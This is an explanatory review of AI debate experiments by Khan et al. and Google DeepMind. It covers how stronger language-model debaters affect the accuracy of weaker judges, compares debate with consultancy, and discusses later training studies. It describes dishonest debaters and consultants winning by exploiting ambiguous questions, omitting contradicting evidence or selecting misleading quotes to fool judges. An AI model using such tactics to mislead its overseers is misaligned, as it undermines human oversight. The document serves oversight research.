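# Debater strength and judge accuracy in Google DeepMind's 2024 debate experiments

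## What is AI debate, and what did the first study of stronger debaters find?

AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means a method for accurately supervising an AI system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Two AI models, usually large language models (LLMs), argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Such a method has to keep working as models improve, so researchers want to know how stronger debaters affect the judge's accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. A few months later, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this on a wider range of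 tasks and found a smaller effect.

### The debate proposal

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not its answers are true. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives an everyday example in which someone asks an AI for a long report on public policy but does not understand the science in it, and so has no good way to tell the AI how to improve it.

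In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI to provide the missing scrutiny. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could never answer alone. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and if her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. The other debater, Bob, points to that half, and they repeat the process until only one number is left and the judge can check whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to add and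 subtract. If Alice's original total was correct, Bob has no way to win.

Irving and colleagues put the general point in terms of complexity theory. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If one model proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which contains both P and NP and covers everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

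Because real debaters are imperfect and judges make mistakes, the proposal also assumes that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. They worry, for instance, that people might believe whichever side already agrees with them.

The assumption that the truth is easier to defend matters for stronger debaters because a more capable model is better both at arguing for the truth and at lying. If the assumption holds and skill lets a debater exploit it, the honest side should gain an advantage as models improve, and the judge should make fewer mistakes. If skill mostly helps the liar, the judge should make more.

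### Baselines and early evidence

When these experiments began, no debater was broadly superhuman, so researchers needed a substitute for debaters who could think better than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested information asymmetry, which means giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. They tried it with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters were two search programs that could see each picture in full, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images.

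Later experiments moved to text and compared debate with two simpler arrangements. In direct question answering, the judge answers without help from a stronger model. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. Experimenters have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy as a baseline, describe it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single expert may be dishonest and no one contradicts it.

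They had nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Kenton and colleagues note that two earlier trials with human debaters on the same dataset had not significantly improved judge accuracy. In the new test, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. Replacing a weak AI debater with a skilled human one therefore raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, but this comparison covers only two levels of skill, and the debaters also differed in being human or AI.

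In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2 to debate such stories, with each side writing one argument without seeing the other's. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on correct answers, so better debaters may not explain the increase. Accuracy showed no strong trend when plotted against the debaters' persuasiveness.

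### How Khan and colleagues built and rated their debaters

Khan and colleagues set out to vary debater strength over a much wider range. Their main experiments were inference-only, meaning that they prompted and sampled from existing models without training them to debate. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that the earlier studies had used. The debaters could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the judge could not. Each question had two answer choices, the correct answer and the wrong answer that human readers had marked as the best distractor. The team kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds had answered correctly.

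A debate ran for three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time in each round. Debaters were prompted to argue for their answer in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and respond to the opponent's attack in the third. Each argument could be up to 150 words. A consultant, who had no opponent, got 300 words so that the judge would read about the same amount in both setups. Debaters could quote the story, and a simple program checked whether the quoted words appeared in it, ignoring punctuation and capitals. The judge was told to trust only quotes that passed this check.

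Much of the judges' accuracy depended on this check on quotes. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left only arguments, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to support it. Accuracy was higher with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

To get debaters of different strengths, the team started from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They strengthened some of these in two ways. In best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of its argument (16, for example), a second model that has not read the story estimates how likely each is to persuade it, and the top-scoring version goes into the debate. In critique-and-refinement, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, a rater picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Various mixtures of the two methods gave 20 debaters.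 Neither method uses the correct answers, so both select for persuasiveness rather than truth.

The debaters then met in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping answers, so that nobody gained from drawing the easier side. From the results Khan and colleagues fitted an Elo rating for each debater, a measure of persuasiveness borrowed from chess. For debaters with ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the predicted share of debates that the first one wins is

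$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%. When a debater rated 141 faces one rated −60, the difference in the exponent is −201, and 10 to the power −201/400 is about 0.31, so the higher-rated debater's predicted win rate is 1/1.31, or about 76%. Only the differences between ratings matter. The team set plain Claude 2.1, with neither method applied, at zero.

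They also fitted two ratings for each debater, one for when it had the correct answer and one for when it had the wrong answer. The first minus the second is its correct-answer advantage. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the same formula converts this advantage into a predicted judge accuracy. No advantage gives 50%, and a 200-point advantage gives about 76%. If both were measured on the same questions, a growing advantage and a more accurate judge would be nearly the same finding. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy on 400 other questions, in debates between copies of one model, so the accuracy result is a real check on the advantage result.

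### What they found

The main comparison used their strongest kind of debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, and 47 questions that both people and models judged.

| Judge | Direct question answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between guessing and reading. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat both baselines for every model judge tested. The human judges were 21 paid annotators. Letting them question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

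Judge accuracy rose with debaters' Elo across the tournament field. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher Elo. In consultancy, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because best-of-N improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement in defending wrong ones. A consultant can also leave out a passage that contradicts its answer, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

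The rise in accuracy depends partly on the choice of judge. GPT-4-Turbo both picked the best-of-N arguments and judged the debates, so the arguments had been selected to persuade the model that judged them. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were less accurate when judging the same debates, but they also did better with stronger debaters, which is evidence against the effect being specific to one model. But when GPT-4-Base picked the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged, the link between Elo and accuracy weakened. Valentine, one of the paper's authors, later commented online that the link might well not hold if debaters set out to exploit a model judge with strange adversarial tactics.

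Human judges are a better test than model judges, but the evidence from them is more limited. GPT-4-Turbo, the debater in the main human experiment, had a rating of 141, averaged over the model judges. Khan and colleagues collected a further 519 human judgements on two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). People judging either one were less accurate than people judging GPT-4-Turbo, by more than the usual variation between batches of questions, which supports the main finding. But accuracy was about the same for the two weaker debaters, even though the rating formula predicts a wider gap between them (Claude 2.1 winning 69% of debates) than between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 (GPT-4-Turbo winning 59%). Ratings from model judges therefore only partly predict human accuracy, and three debaters are too few to show how human accuracy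 changes with debater skill.

In two-thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. A stronger model should miss fewer such passages, but its opponent will also get better at finding misleading ones, so the error count alone doesn't show which side gains more.

All of these gains come from questions about a hidden text. Khan and colleagues also tested debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 in every role and the judge and debaters seeing the same information. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of the ten. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on tasks such as MMLU, a broad exam-style test. They suggest that a judge who already knows something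 about the question can ignore the debate, and that a weak judge may not be able to weigh the arguments. The debaters also tended to concede when they had to defend a plainly false answer. Conceding makes the judge look accurate without testing it, which is one reason the team tuned its debaters to raise Elo rather than judge accuracy.

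## How did DeepMind test debate, and on which tasks did it help the judge?

Hiding a text from the judge is one way to make the judge weaker than the debaters. Future AI systems may also know more than people and be better at mathematics and logic, so Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of gaps between judge and debaters. Debaters can help a judge who has not read a story mainly by supplying the right passages, but a judge who has all the information and reasons poorly needs them to point out the mistakes in an argument, which is the kind of help Irving and colleagues designed debate to give.

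The team took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about 5 million calls to language models over the whole study. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants. All four judges were language models: Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma was the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were roughly level, and Pro 1.5 was the best.

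### The nine tasks

On extractive tasks, the debaters can read and quote an article that the judge cannot see. Closed tasks have no article, so the debaters and the judge have the same information. The multimodal task includes images, which the judge can also see.

| Type | Dataset | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY | Understanding of long stories |
| Extractive | BoolQ | Yes-or-no facts from short Wikipedia articles |
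| Extractive | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science, with an expert's explanation as the article |
| Closed | MMLU | School and college knowledge in many subjects |
| Closed | GSM8KQA | Grade-school mathematics problems, answered with short programs |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Logical deduction from a list of stated facts |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
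| Closed | GPQA | Very hard science, with no explanation |
| Multimodal | MMMU | College-level questions that combine text and images |

Every question had two possible answers. When a dataset offered more, the team usually kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random.

One BoolQ question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater defending "true" quotes this sentence and argues that the cystic duct must therefore be part of the common bile duct. The opponent quotes the same sentence to show that they are separate structures. The judge cannot read the article, but the quoted sentence is enough to settle the question.

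In GSM8KQA, by contrast, the judge must decide which of two short programs correctly solves a math problem, and can read both programs. In one problem, Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the program must compute how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The answer is 5, because 120 pages take 15 times as long as 8 pages, which is 300 minutes. If the wrong program returns 300, the honest debater can point out that it never converts minutes to hours, but the judge could have noticed this alone. To get realistic mistakes, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 programs for each problem and ran them to find one that gave the right result and one that did not.

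### How the debates and consultancies ran

The team adapted the prompts of Khan and colleagues and kept their format of three rounds, in which both debaters write simultaneously with a limit of 150 words a turn. Debaters could reason privately before writing. In the main experiments, Pro 1.5 generated four versions of each argument and selected the most persuasive (best-of-4).

The team ran consultancy twice on every question, once for each answer. In one example from TruthfulQA, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant responded with a vaguer claim about a 1990s program called Handtalk and never named an opponent, so the judge chose the other answer, 2016.

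Each judge also answered the questions directly. On extractive tasks, it did so both with and without the article, so the team could compare its accuracy after a debate with its accuracy with the full text.

### Debate against consultancy

To check whether a difference between two methods could be luck, the team repeatedly shuffled the two methods' scores on the same questions and counted how often a difference at least as large as the real one appeared. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced such a difference, and the team treated values below 0.05 as significant.

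Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, though its lead on multimodal tasks is less certain. Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other methods on multimodal questions, but they note in an appendix that the p-value for debate against consultancy on those questions is not low.

They also concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a useful AI adviser would be right much more often. A debate researcher defended the choice in a discussion under Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which proposed a stronger baseline. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always believing it. Assigning answers at random removes that shortcut, so the judge's score reflects what it learned from the exchange. Roger agreed that this helps find faults in a debate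 method, but argued that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

### Debate against answering alone

Direct question answering is a more informative baseline because it shows whether the judge gains anything from the stronger model. The table compares how each judge did in debate with how it did answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Extractive | Closed | Multimodal |
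|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Text-only model |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Text-only model |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma, so the benefit Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY extends to other hidden texts and other models. But all four judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. This falls short of the theory of debate, which implies that debate should work about as well as giving the judge the full information, or even better (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, 2024).

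On closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as judges. They think Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge. Of the two remaining judges, one showed a small gain with debate, with a p-value just under 0.05, and the other showed a difference that could be due to chance. Because four judges were tested, this is weak evidence that debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge.

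### Were the judges the problem?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison favours direct answering because of how developers train models. Developers choose training methods partly by how well models do on benchmarks, which usually consist of direct questions, and users mostly ask direct questions too, so judging a debate is less familiar to the models. Shah and colleagues likewise thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the models were bad at judging them.

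The DeepMind team read 24 closed-task debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. Poor debating by the honest side explained only three of the 24 mistakes. Better judges would probably have avoided many of the logical errors, but the ambiguous questions would still have been a problem.

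Simple changes to the judge's prompt did not significantly improve its accuracy. Giving the judge six examples made no significant difference, though this is a much weaker remedy than the extra training the team proposed. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought) either made no significant difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that works through a question itself may ignore better reasoning from the debaters.

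Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect either. In a single round both sides write at once, so neither can reply to the other. The judges' gains on extractive tasks therefore seem to come from seeing the evidence for both answers, and rebuttal seems to add little. The original argument for debate, however, relies on each side exposing the other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate, but they think models trained to debate might make better use of later rounds.

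Letting one debater write second, after seeing the other's latest argument, made no significant difference to average accuracy. Judges often favoured answers in a particular position, either first or second, and this bias was stronger in debate than in the other methods. Khan and colleagues recommended judging each question twice with the answer order swapped, but Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order gave similar average accuracy with half as many judgements.

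The direct test would be to train the judges. In 2024, Shah and colleagues planned to do this before training the debaters. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of their oversight team's effort was going into debate experiments, but they had not yet published the results.

### What happens when the model picks its own side?

Assigning answers allows a clean comparison, but in practice an AI would usually choose which answer to defend. Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer. Kenton and colleagues added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer and an equally capable opponent must defend the other.

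The researchers reused their existing transcripts for open consultancy and open debate. They asked Pro 1.5 each question directly, giving it the article on extractive tasks, and treated its answer as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept only the conversations in which the consultant had defended that answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending it as the protagonist. The judge had therefore seen nothing to indicate that a model preferred one of the answers. Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones.

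In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right answer. Judges were also worse at catching these mistakes than at catching consultants that had been assigned a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average. A consultant told to defend a 1996 victory at Go may be easier to expose than one that has made a subtle mistake.

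Judges caught far more of the protagonist's mistakes in open debate than in consultancy. When the protagonist in a debate picks the wrong answer, its opponent defends the correct one and has a reason to point out the missing evidence or the faulty step. Consultancy has no opponent, so the judge has to think of the right question to ask.

When the protagonist picks the right answer, however, the opponent is arguing for the wrong one and sometimes wins. Judges were therefore somewhat less accurate on these questions than in open consultancy. Whether debate raises accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which it chooses correctly, $l$ the accuracy that debate loses on those questions, and $g$ the accuracy that it gains on the rest. Debate comes out ahead only if

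$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l$$

The gain would have to be more than seven times the loss on extractive tasks, where $p$ is 0.88, more than five times the loss on closed tasks, and about two and a half times the loss on the multimodal task. In the experiment, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate on extractive tasks. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

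Kenton and colleagues still think debate has an advantage as a training method. Training would reinforce any mistake the judge accepts, so they consider it especially important that the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. But a judge that rejects correct answers also gives the model bad feedback, and an experiment without training cannot show which error does more harm.

In comments on Kenton and colleagues' work, Roger objected that open consultancy was meant to find out what an AI believes, not to catch its honest mistakes. Roger had suggested taking the trained consultant's own choice as the final answer. In this experiment, accepting Pro 1.5's choices would score 88%, 84% and 71% on the three types of task. The team replied that they had used the judge's verdict to study the feedback a consultant would receive in training. Roger was more interested in whether a consultant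 trained to be as convincing as possible would learn to defend what it thinks is true, or would switch to a false answer whenever that was easier to argue for.

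## How much did stronger debaters help the judge, and why less than before?

In the DeepMind study, stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, and mainly on extractive tasks. Both the tasks and the experimental design may have made the gain smaller than the one Khan and colleagues found.

### How DeepMind varied debater strength

DeepMind's main debates all used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater, so Kenton and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test the effect of debater strength. They compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, without seeing its opponent's.

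The team sampled 512 pairings, split equally among the datasets, and Pro 1.5 picked the winner of each debate. From the results, they calculated each debater's Elo rating and correct-answer advantage. They then repeated the analysis with Pro 1.0 as the judge.

Kenton and colleagues do not say how they measured the judge's accuracy for each debater. Khan and colleagues measured it in debates between copies of the same model. If Kenton and colleagues counted every debate a model took part in, accuracy would also depend on how evenly matched the opponents were. Suppose two debaters each have a correct-answer advantage of 200 points. If they are equally strong, Khan and colleagues' formula predicts that the judge will be right 76% of the time. If one is 200 points stronger, the judge will be right 91% of the time when the stronger debater has the correct answer, but only 50% when the weaker one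 has it. The average is about 70%, so uneven matches would lower the accuracy recorded for the strongest and weakest debaters.

### What happened to the judge's accuracy

On extractive tasks, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues describe the overall gain as marginal. They show these results in graphs and give no accuracy figures or slope in the text.

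The DeepMind paper lists among its main findings that stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy "across a range of tasks". Five of the eight text datasets are closed tasks, and the results on those support this claim only weakly. The paper is more cautious later, where it suggests that the finding of Khan and colleagues may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this was clearest on closed tasks. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew with Elo, but here it rose only slightly on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. If both debaters improve but the advantage stays the same, the judge will be no more accurate than before.

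Picking the best of four arguments (best-of-4) raised the Elo of Pro 1.5 without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because they use best-of-N as a stand-in for training a model to win. But best-of-4 is a fairly small improvement, so it might raise accuracy by too little to detect. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo judging, the best-of-4 versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the plain versions in 60% and 62% of debates. With best-of-16, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat its plain version in 77%.

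The ratings may also reflect the judges' preferences for certain models. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than Kenton and colleagues expected from its general ability. Kenton and colleagues suspect self-preference bias, in which models favour their own writing or that of related models. The Pro 1.0 judge also gave relatively higher ratings to Gemma 7B, another Google model. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of this bias among their judges. Claude 2.1 ranked its own best-of-16 version seventh out of 20 debaters, while GPT-4-Turbo, which had selected that version's arguments, ranked it fourth. Kenton and colleagues compared only five debaters, so a single misleading rating could noticeably change the trend.

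### How the two experiments differed

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | QuALITY | Extractive and closed tasks |
| Debaters | 20, built from four models | 5, built from four models |
| Weakest and strongest models | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo | Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Rounds | 3 | 1 |
| Debates used for the ratings | About 23,000 | 512 |
| Largest best-of-N | 32 | 4 |
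| How best-of-N chose arguments | GPT-4-Turbo scored each one separately | Pro 1.5 compared all four |
| Main judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Other judges | Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.0 |
| Elo fit | Divisor of 400, squared error | Divisor of 500, log-likelihood |
| Debates used for judge accuracy | Copies of one model, on 400 other questions | Not stated |

Elo points do not mean the same thing in the two studies. A 200-point lead means a 76% win rate with the divisor of 400 that Khan and colleagues used, but 72% with the divisor of 500 that Kenton and colleagues give. The ratings also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues found that debaters' ratings were more spread out under stronger judges, because those judges were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The change in judge accuracy per Elo point would therefore be hard to compare between the studies,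 even if both teams had published it.

The DeepMind ratings are also much less precise than those from the earlier tournament. Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so the 512 pairings probably came from the eight text datasets, with 64 from each. That would mean 192 debates on extractive tasks, or about 77 per debater, which gives each debater's win rate a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. In the earlier tournament, each debater had about 2,300 debates, for a margin of about 2 points. Random errors in the ratings tend to make a real link between Elo and accuracy look weaker. But they do not explain why the link was weaker on closed tasks, because there would have been more debates on those than on extractive tasks.

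Using a single round probably did not lower average accuracy, since extra rounds had not helped in DeepMind's other debates and the model judges used by Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds. But a single round could hide differences between debaters, because a model that is good at rebuttal has no chance to rebut. Neither team reports whether Elo predicts accuracy better in longer debates.

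The two teams also selected best-of-N arguments differently. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score each argument against a dummy opponent that only asserted it was right. Kenton and colleagues lacked access to the probabilities this method needs, and they thought it made more sense to compare the real arguments with each other.

Using different models to select and judge arguments can affect the link between debaters' Elo ratings and judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues found a weaker link when they used GPT-4-Base as the selector, but they reused the debaters' original ratings, which may not have fitted debaters whose arguments a different model had chosen. A mismatch between selector and judge cannot explain DeepMind's main result, because Pro 1.5 was both the selector and the judge, and four of the five debaters did not use best-of-N at all.

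### How much the judge depends on the debaters

Kenton and colleagues suggest that debater strength matters more on extractive tasks because the judge needs the debaters to tell it what is in the article. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) similarly argues that hiding the text in its own debates makes the outcome more sensitive to the debaters' reasoning skill, because the judge has to decide from the arguments alone. That argument motivates the design but does not test Kenton and colleagues' explanation.

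A calculation shows how this could produce the closed-task results. Suppose one debater wins 76% of its debates against another when the judge relies on their arguments, but the judge already knows the answer to half the questions and always picks it. Each debater argues for the correct answer half the time, so each wins half of those debates. The stronger debater's overall win rate falls to 63%, and its lead shrinks from 200 Elo points to about 92 on the scale used by Khan and colleagues.

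The judge's accuracy will also change less with debater strength, because the debaters can influence its answer on only half the questions. On the other half, whichever debater has the correct answer wins, which gives even a poor debater a large correct-answer advantage. This matches Kenton and colleagues' results on closed tasks, where ratings were close together, accuracy varied little, and the advantage was positive but did not clearly grow. The explanation is still an inference, because Kenton and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would rate the debaters separately on questions that the judge gets wrong when it answers alone.

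Harder questions would not necessarily solve the problem, because the debaters may not know the answers either. Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, a very hard science test, after seeing no general benefit on easier benchmarks without hidden information. They had the impression that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively, so they did not help the judge. Stronger debaters can help most on questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. Hiding a story from the judge creates many such questions.

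The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, since neither found a broad benefit from debate when the judge had the same information. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls DeepMind's closed-task results "a little bit disappointing". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports results consistent with DeepMind's mixed findings. But it kept the debater the same and varied the judge, so it does not show what a stronger debater would add.

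### Quotes and the choice of article

Verified quotes probably account for part of the larger gain on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate without verified quotes, and that stronger debaters used more of them and made up fewer quotes. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. A stronger debater on QuALITY can help the judge just by finding better passages. Closed tasks have no article to quote, so a stronger debater has to help in some other way, such as by explaining a mistake in reasoning.

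Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising advanced AI would usually have such a reliable way to check evidence. Khan and colleagues also see the need for verified evidence as a limit on their results, and suggest that debates in other fields could use different kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

Debaters could also use quotes on DeepMind's extractive tasks, so quotes do not explain why the gain was modest there. One possible reason is that the articles were less essential or easier to use. Language models probably know many of the facts in BoolQ already, as Kenton and colleagues point out, so the judge may not need the article. In GPQA-extractive, the article is an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so even a fairly weak debater may find the decisive passage, which would leave a stronger one less room to improve. In QuALITY,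 by contrast, the judge needs the story and the debaters must search a long text for the right evidence.

The wrong answers may also matter, because the best distractors used for QuALITY may be harder to reject than the random wrong answers that the DeepMind team used for most other multiple-choice datasets. Comparing the two studies on QuALITY alone would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues do not report separate Elo results for that dataset.

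### Whose mistakes can a better debater fix?

The two teams also examined why judges chose wrong answers, and found different problems. In Khan and colleagues' human-judged debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotes. In 26% of the mistakes, that debater failed to respond properly to its opponent. Faulty logic by the judge contributed to only 2% of the mistakes.

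In DeepMind's sample from PrOntoQA, the logical deduction task, the judge's faulty logic caused nearly all the mistakes, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. The team created the wrong answers by reversing statements in a correct chain of reasoning, for example changing "is" to "is not", so the judge had all the facts it needed to find the error.

A stronger debater can find a missing quote or respond to an attack that a weaker one would ignore. It may also explain a logical error more clearly, but this helps only if the judge can follow the explanation. A stronger debater could therefore fix more of the mistakes on QuALITY than on PrOntoQA. This comparison is limited because the QuALITY mistakes came from people judging stories, while the PrOntoQA mistakes came from a small sample of Pro 1.5's judgments on logic puzzles.

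On TruthfulQA, the dishonest debater often won by exploiting an ambiguous question, and in two other debates it drew the judge's attention to only part of the question. Greater skill could help the honest debater expose these tactics but could also help the dishonest debater use them.

If the judge is what limits accuracy, improving the judge should let stronger debaters help more. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* provides some evidence for this. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to judge, its accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo. Without this training, none of the debaters made GPT-3.5 more accurate than a judge that had not seen the debate.

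## Have later experiments found larger gains from stronger debaters?

The debaters in the main 2024 experiments were existing models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't provide direct evidence about debate as a training method, the use Irving and colleagues intended. Training can teach a model new tactics, which may inform or mislead the judge, whereas best-of-N can only select the most persuasive of the arguments the model already tends to write.

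Researchers have since trained debaters, but few experiments have repeated the 2024 test, in which debaters get stronger while the judge stays the same. Of those that have, one trained debaters on QuALITY and another compared 13 existing models. Most of the others test whether a critic improves a model's answers, or only whether debate helps at all.

### Stronger debaters with the same judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They scored each version by the judge's average confidence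 in that debater's answer at the end, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring version more likely.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. It never trained on the new debaters' transcripts, so, unlike in Radhakrishnan's experiment, the results cannot be due to the judge improving.

After Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater through self-play, it beat the version trained only by imitation on 82.5% of questions, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate ($p < 10^{-6}$). This confirms with training what Khan and colleagues found with best-of-N, that stronger debaters make the judge more accurate, but accuracy rose much less than the win rate. The two studies' win rates are not comparable, because Arnesen and colleagues decided each winner by combining two debates on the same question, with the debaters switching sides. When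 they trained consultants in a similar way, the judge believed the consultants more often but was no more accurate.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Rebuttal seems to have added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided speeches whose writers never saw each other's arguments. It was equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates. The debaters therefore seem to have helped mainly by finding evidence in the story, which fits DeepMind's result on extractive tasks. The experiment didn't test closed tasks.

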